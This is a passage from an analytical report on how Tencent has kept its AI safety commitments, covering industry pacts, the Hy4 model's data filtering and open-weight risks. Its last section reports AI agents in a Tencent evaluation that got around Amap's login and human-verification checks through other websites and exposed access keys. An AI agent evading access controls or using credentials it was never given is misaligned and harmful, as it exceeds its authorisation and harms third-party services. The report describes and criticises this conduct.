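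Singer says the organisers approached Chinese companies before the Seoul summit but does not say which ones, so Tencent may have declined an invitation or never received one.

### What the signers disclosed

To follow up on the Commitments, CAICT asked signers to send details by 15 March 2025, including how they organised their safety teams and what datasets they used for safety evaluations. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, and cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks as references.

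The results appeared on a public website in July 2025. By then five more companies had signed: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, and the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. Of the 22 signers, 18 had disclosed their practices. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a research report on AI safety governance, counts 43 practices in areas such as team structures, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response. There were still 22 signers when that report came out in January 2026, and no later round of signing or disclosure is known.

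The 18 companies gave 43 practices for six promises, an average of fewer than three per company. The summaries are also short, and Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the 2025 World AI Conference describes them as "relatively generic", with little detail about what individual companies do.

CAICT's report does not name the 18 companies, so it does not confirm that Tencent was one of them. However, it uses Tencent as an example three times. The first example is AI Infra Guard, a tool developed by Tencent's Zhuque Lab that scans the software on which AI models run. It identifies which components a system uses, out of about 30 it recognises, and checks them for known weaknesses. The second is Tencent's monitoring of new vulnerabilities with the help of an AI-SBOM, an inventory of the components inside an AI system. The third is Tencent's AI safety governance body, which the report mentions only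 briefly.

These examples provide the strongest evidence for the fourth promise, on infrastructure. But CAICT lists the vulnerability monitoring among commercial products, so it may be better evidence of what Tencent sells than of how Tencent protects its own models.

In November 2026, Zhu Dianjun, a Tencent group vice-president, gave Science and Technology Daily a fuller account of the company's controls on agents. He said Tencent gives each agent an identity and limits its permissions. Staff can monitor an agent, intervene or stop it at any point, and the system automatically blocks high-risk operations. Tencent also logs which data agents access, which tools they call and which tasks they carry out. It encrypts data throughout and keeps a means of recovering data lost by accident. For sensitive tasks, it supports confidential computing, which protects data while it is being processed.

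The table sets these statements, and those in Tencent's ESG report for 2025, against the six promises.

| Promise | What Tencent or CAICT has described | What outsiders still cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Safety team and baselines | An AI Technical Committee and "safety red lines" (ESG report) | Where the red lines are |
| Model testing | Red-teaming and reviews before launch (ESG report) | Test results, and whether a product ever failed |
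| Data security | Encryption, access records and confidential computing for agents (Science and Technology Daily) | Whether the controls work, and which products have them |
| Infrastructure security | AI Infra Guard and vulnerability monitoring (CAICT) | How far Tencent uses them on its own models |
| Transparency | Explanations or labels about what AI can and cannot do (ESG report) | How complete these are across more than 700 product uses |
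| Frontier safety research | Agents that staff can monitor and stop (Science and Technology Daily) | What research the controls rest on, and how agents behave under attack |

The table has some evidence for every promise Tencent made, but the evidence for frontier research is limited because it is a control built into a product, not a published study. Nearly all of the evidence comes from Tencent itself. Some of it dates from more than a year after the July 2025 disclosures, so the table shows what Tencent has made public since signing, not what it sent to CAICT.

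### Who checks the disclosures

Apparently, nobody yet checks whether companies' disclosures are true. CAICT collects and publishes them, and in July 2025 it promised to use "testing and verification" to put the companies' promises into practice. In a report six months later, CAICT still treated this as future work, suggesting that trials in controlled environments and cooperation with third parties could help to verify the disclosures.

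CAICT has some of the means to do this. Its safety benchmark, built with more than 30 organisations, has over a million test items and more than 20 methods of attack. Running it on a Tencent model would give independent evidence about the second promise, on testing. It could not show whether Tencent encrypts its data or has an emergency plan, because checking those would require access to the company's internal systems. CAICT is also not fully independent of the companies it would be checking. Its January 2026 report thanks Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, among others, for guidance and support.

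A recent American pledge is more explicit about outside review than the Chinese text, whose only provision for outside checking is to accept "the oversight of all stakeholders". At the White House on 29 September 2026, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company signed an agreement on frontier models. According to China National Radio, companies should have independent outside reviewers evaluate their controls, and an independent board committee should make sure that the companies fix any problems. The American pledge is voluntary, like the Chinese one, and has no penalties.

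### The CnAISDA framework of July 2025

A revised version of the promises came out at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. The session was hosted by the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of institutions launched that February as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Before the conference, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace had called it an early test of the network's influence in China, which would depend partly on whether concrete commitments followed.

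The security news site 安全内参 published the new text, the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework, in full with CAICT's announcement. The text changed little, and its first five promises are essentially the same as before. A new seventh promise commits companies to take part in international discussions of AI safety, to share what they learn about managing risk, and to support public education and training in AI skills.

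The sixth promise changed more. Companies now undertake to prevent risks in "frontier fields" and to assess how people might abuse AI in high-risk situations. Concordia AI saw slightly more emphasis on frontier safety, but noted that the framework does not define the risks and no longer mentions agents or robots. The promise is now firmer about misuse, but it also drops the phrase "uncontrollable elements" and is less explicit about AI that escapes human control.

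Tencent and other companies probably did not sign this version separately. The framework was issued in the name of CnAISDA's members, and the founding members are universities, state-backed laboratories and government think tanks, with no companies among them. The published text does not list any company signers, and CAICT's January 2026 report gives 22 signers for the original Commitments but no number for the framework. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* nevertheless treats the framework as a second round of commitments and calls DeepSeek "conspicuously absent". Most likely, CAICT revised the text without holding a new signing. In that case, DeepSeek's absence means very little, and Tencent remains bound only by what it signed in December 2024.

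### The agent pacts of 2026

Agents had been dropped from the sixth promise, but a year later separate pacts covered them. In July 2026 the Internet Society of China, an industry association, released a self-discipline pact on how agents collect, process and use personal information. TechNode names Tencent, Baidu, Alibaba and Volcano Engine among the first 31 companies to sign. 雷峰网's *《智能体个人信息保护自律公约》发布 31家企业共促AI生态规范* (2026) also lists the delivery company Meituan, and reports that the pact was released at a forum on users' rights during the China Internet Conference. Neither account credits Tencent with any of the drafting.

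The association released a separate pact on mini-programs, the small apps that run inside a larger one. Tencent signed it along with Ant, Baidu and other platform operators. Tencent has more at stake than most signatories because WeChat hosts a very large number of mini-programs.

Tencent had a clearer role in the pact released on 4 November 2026 at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. According to 快科技's *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026), CAICT drafted it with Tencent, Ant, Alibaba, Douyin, Huawei, Baidu and others, twenty organisations in all. The China Federation of Internet Societies organised the work. This is the first of the shared Chinese pledges with a published account that lists Tencent as a drafter, although the account doesn't specify which company wrote which clause. It names eighteen of the twenty organisations, and SenseTime and Megvii are not among them.

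The pact has eight measures. Under those on safety, companies should assess risks in advance, monitor agents while they run, control their behaviour, and cut them off automatically if something goes wrong. Companies should also try to make sure that the models, plug-ins and skills an agent uses come from reliable sources. They agree to share information about risks and deal with them jointly, to prevent agents from exceeding their permissions, leaking private data or getting out of control. Tencent has thus again endorsed a text that covers loss of control. The controls that Zhu described closely match these clauses, but Zhu was speaking for one of the pact's drafters, and nobody outside Tencent has reported testing the controls.

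Much of the pact is about business. Three of its measures cover trust between agents, shared infrastructure for connecting them, and making different companies' agents work together. Two more promote the use of agents across industry and wider access to the technology. An agent on an Honor or Oppo phone is much more useful if it can act inside other companies' apps, including WeChat, so the phone makers among the drafters clearly stand to benefit from these measures. Tencent has reason to be more careful about opening up its platform. Under the pact, companies should lower barriers in an "orderly" way, through negotiation between equals and with respect for each side's rights, so Tencent has plenty of room to decide whom to let in.

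The companies promise to take the lead in carrying out the pact and to accept supervision by industry bodies and the public. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) mentions no inspections or penalties, as with the Commitments.

The Wuzhen pact also complicates Singer's argument that alliance documents come first and regulation follows. In this case, an official policy document on agents first called for stronger self-discipline in the industry, and CAICT and the companies wrote the pact in response. Tencent helped draft the pact, but the government had already decided there should be one.

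## How do outside analysts judge Tencent's role, and what does its conduct show?

A 2019 TechNode commentary on the Beijing AI Principles credited Tencent with the most comprehensive public discussion of AI principles to come out of China. It was referring to a December 2018 speech by Jason Si, which described Tencent's approach "in quite specific terms" but, in the commentary's view, without enough detail to persuade a reasonable sceptic who hadn't seen the principles in practice.

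The praise is out of date, since SenseTime has published far more about its procedures than Tencent has. The criticism still applies because Tencent's 2026 principles mention "safety red lines" that outsiders cannot read.

TechNode also found it hard to take Chinese AI ethics seriously while the government was using AI for mass surveillance, and wrote that almost every Chinese technology giant was involved. Its examples were Alibaba, Huawei, Baidu and the insurer Ping An. Tencent was not among them, so this criticism of the industry and the state provides no specific evidence about Tencent.

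### What analysts say about Chinese companies as a group

Karson Elmgren, Scott Singer and Oliver Guest judged China as a whole more harshly in AI Frontiers in October 2025. They called its AI safety ecosystem "far less mature" than the American one, in both technical work and policy, and thought China treated frontier safety as secondary to AI development and economic growth. The strongest Chinese work they described came from the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, which, with Concordia AI, had published a detailed process for managing frontier risks and assessed various Chinese and foreign models against it.

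The paper mentions Tencent only as a signer of the AI Safety Commitments. Its most damaging finding is that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. This applies to Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, but not to Tencent, which never signed the Seoul commitments. The paper adds that compliance with them is patchy around the world, not just in China.

A reader's comment under the article called their remark about DeepSeek's absence from the CnAISDA framework "highly misleading". The reader said that the framework was the AIIA's plan for future work, so naturally no company had signed it yet, and that DeepSeek and other large companies had just disclosed how they were carrying out the original promises.

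CAICT's record mostly supports the reader's view. It lists no signers for the framework, so DeepSeek would be no more absent than Tencent. But it doesn't name the companies that made disclosures, so it can't show that DeepSeek was one of them. The framework also reads as a list of promises rather than a work plan.

Elmgren, Singer and Guest's better suggestion is to watch whether Chinese developers keep their commitments. Outsiders can do this with Tencent's release of a new flagship model in November 2026.

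### What Tencent did with Hy4

Tencent (2026) launched the model, Hy4, on 4 November and said it would release the weights and system cards "in the coming days". A system card is a developer's description of a model's safety tests and known risks. Both appeared on 20 November, according to 凤凰网科技's *腾讯混元Hy4正式开源，覆盖四大开源社区* (2026), so Tencent kept this promise. Customers could use Hy4 through Tencent's own products for sixteen days before the card was available, but developers who downloaded the weights could read it from the start.

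Hy4 is a large, fairly capable model with 770 billion parameters, about 49 billion of which are active for each token (a word or piece of a word). It can interpret images and video, and it is Tencent's first model in the series that can operate a computer, through either a command line or on-screen windows and buttons.

Tencent's main precaution was to limit cybersecurity material in the training data to "defensive" content, filtering out exploit development, reverse engineering and penetration testing, according to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026). Chang (2026), in *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety*, describes the limits as a guard against harmful biological research too, but the topics Reuters lists all concern hacking.

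Filtering the training data makes particular sense for an open-weight model. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can screen users' requests and the model's answers. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without those screens and train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. If the model never learned much about writing exploits, an attacker who removes these safeguards will get less help from it.

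An attacker could still restore the missing knowledge through further training. Hy4's Apache 2.0 licence permits modification, and Tencent provides resources for further training, as TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026) notes. Tencent also released the pretrained base model, which has not yet been trained to follow instructions. The filter makes misuse harder and more expensive without ruling it out. Defence and attack also overlap, because Tencent trained Hy4 to find software vulnerabilities so that people can fix them, and attackers look for the same vulnerabilities.

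Some descriptions of the model are therefore too strong. Techkoll's *Tencent och Moonshot AI begränsar hackningsförmågan i öppna AI-modeller* (2026), an AI-written summary of a South China Morning Post analysis, says Tencent removed Hy4's ability to hack. According to Reuters, Tencent itself claimed to have limited the model's potential "offensive" capabilities.

Tencent also tested the finished model. Its security specialists found no sign of a heightened risk that people would use Hy4 to break into software or get around protections, according to InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти «роззброюють» ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian retelling of a Reuters report. They also found that the model could not make harmful biological experiments substantially easier. BigGo Finance's *Tencent AI Chief* (2026) reports that Tencent concluded the model's biological capabilities were well below "high-risk thresholds".

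The tests and conclusions are Tencent's own. 凤凰网科技 reports that the system card covers the methods, results and known risks, but the article gives none of the results. Because anyone can modify the model, the most informative test would be to retrain it on the filtered material and measure how much hacking skill returns. Testing the model only as released would provide much weaker evidence of what a determined attacker could do. Who ran the tests and what result would have counted as high risk also matter.

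Hy4 is the best evidence so far that Tencent acts in line with the AI Safety Commitments. Tencent took some identifiable action on its promises about testing, transparency and open release, and the data filter is a more specific precaution than any in the Commitments.

The Commitments may not be the reason Tencent did this. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, is not among the 22 signers, yet it restricted the offensive cyber capabilities of its newest model a month before Tencent did. Reuters connects Tencent's release to a series of AI-driven cyberattacks around the world. Those attacks put pressure on signers and non-signers alike, and they probably explain the restrictions better than a pledge made two years earlier.

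The precautions that Tencent emphasised are also mostly about misuse by people. Tencent's launch announcement described Hy4 as "advancing into the next stage" of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. Hy4 had already optimised the infrastructure for pretraining smaller models with the same architecture. Tencent presented this as a research achievement, but two months earlier TC260's third safety framework had treated self-improving AI as a danger. A data filter on hacking does little to reduce that danger.

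### An outside score, and a gap in what it covers

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, has independently tested Tencent's Hy4. *腾讯混元Hy4去同福客栈打工，干得怎么样？* (数智奔流, 2026) reports that the model scored 35 on the company's general intelligence index, which placed it second among Chinese laboratories, behind Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46. The index measures capability, not safety.

Another of the company's results bears more directly on Tencent's promises. On a benchmark of how reliable a model's knowledge is, Hy4 gave an answer in 89 percent of the cases where it lacked the knowledge to do so, instead of admitting this. Tencent announced a more favorable result from internal evaluations, in which Hy4's hallucination rate fell to 7.2 percent, from 12.95 percent for the preview version.

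Both figures can be right. Artificial Analysis looked only at questions that the model could not answer correctly, while Tencent's rate probably covers a wider set of tasks, including many that the model handles well. But a user who saw only the 7.2 percent figure would have a poor idea of how Hy4 responds to questions it cannot answer correctly. Tencent's fourth responsible AI principle is to tell users what its AI cannot do, and the 89 percent figure shows a limit that users need to know about.

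### The argument over open weights

Tencent has released the weights of every large language model in its Hy series, from the Hy3 preview to the smaller Hy4 flash. Its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, expects AI to reach a critical threshold in biology soon, which could speed up drug discovery but also bring risks of bioweapons and new pandemics, BigGo Finance reported. He still doesn't think closing off models is the answer, according to the headline of a report in the technology publication The Decoder, cited by Techkoll.

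Supporters of open weights have a practical case. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that Chinese open models give users cheaper alternatives to OpenAI and Anthropic that they can customise and run on their own machines. *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* (Wei, 2026) argues that closed models aren't inherently safer. The cyberattack in the title was on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. It is a reasonable example of how defenders can benefit from a model that doesn't depend on a foreign company's restrictions, though it is only one incident.

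The case against open-weight models is that developers lose control of them after release, since anyone with enough computing power can use them for any purpose, including cyberattacks. The title of CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* makes the same point. Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, sees the popularity of these models as a sign that developer-controlled safeguards have limits. Those limits are a problem for any policy that relies on AI companies to police their users.

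The danger Hy4 adds depends on what other models people can download. Kimi K3.1 Pro is also open-weight and scored well above Hy4 on the Artificial Analysis index, so withholding Hy4 would probably have denied attackers very little. But every developer outside first place can make the same argument, and freely available models keep getting more capable. The argument is weakest in biology, the field that worries Yao. If a model did cross a dangerous threshold there, its developer would have only one chance to notice, before publishing the weights.

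Tencent's reference to "high-risk thresholds" implies that it has some idea of where those thresholds lie. But of the two sets of commitments, only the Seoul commitments could oblige Tencent to withhold a model that crossed one, which is the main reason its absence from them matters.

The government may end up making the decision. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for China to "encourage open source and openness", which some observers took as a full endorsement of open weights. Webster disagrees, because Xi also called in that speech for greater awareness of risk and for AI to stay secure and controllable. Webster thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness with these concerns. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that policy analysts quoted by the South China Morning Post had already warned that regulation might soon change.

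### Agents on Alibaba's map service

On 14 October 2026, a few weeks before the Hy4 launch, the independent group Swarmcha.se published a report that put Tencent in a more awkward position. The group investigates unusual online behaviour by AI agents, and its report described agents that had been trying to get data from Amap, Alibaba's map service. According to National Business Daily's *研究报告称大批AI智能体"盯上"高德地图* (2026), the agents repeatedly tried to get around Amap's protections between 28 September and 8 October. The researchers had counted at least 35,300 requests by 5 October.

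The agents seemed to be answering specific questions, such as which entrance to a certain zoo most Amap users navigated to, and were not copying the whole map. When Amap asked them to log in or prove that they were human, they looked for other ways in. They passed requests through other websites, used access keys that someone had left exposed in public code, and asked the researchers for help. The researchers traced the main traffic to Tencent Cloud addresses.

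Within days, Tencent said publicly that the activity came from an evaluation of other companies' models and that some agents had browsed in unexpected ways, according to Beijing News' *智能体试图绕过限制访问高德地图信息？腾讯回应* (2026). Its review found no evidence of deliberate targeting or coordination. A person close to Tencent had told the researchers that this was a temporary project run by a different team from the one that develops Tencent's Hunyuan models, and that the review had found no break-in to any outside system.

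The explanation is plausible. The zoo question looks like a test item, and Ethan Elasky, who co-wrote the report, agreed that the agents did not appear to have broken into other systems. He also considered the episode far smaller than the summer's attack on Hugging Face, which involved OpenAI's agents. But the lack of a break-in does not make the agents' conduct acceptable. Using somebody else's exposed key may not count as hacking in Tencent's sense, yet it is hard to see who authorised it.

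The fact that other companies made the models also does little to excuse Tencent, because its staff chose the tasks, ran the agents and decided how freely they could reach the internet. Tencent had promised in the AI Safety Commitments to assess "uncontrollable elements" in agents, with no exception for agents that run on someone else's model.

The requests also began at an unfortunate time, less than two weeks after Zhu Dianjun spoke at a security forum in Jinan on 15 September. China Science Daily's *腾讯朱殿君：模型能力越强，安全责任越重* (2026) reported that he told the forum Tencent had built a "security sandbox" to limit what agents may do. The other controls he described were much the same as those he later set out for Science and Technology Daily.

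Either those controls did not cover the evaluation project or they failed to stop it. The first seems more likely, since the project was temporary and run by a research team. It would also be the more familiar failure, in which a company protects its experiments less carefully than its products. Tencent said it was strengthening its network access controls and its monitoring of agents, which comes close to admitting that neither was good enough.
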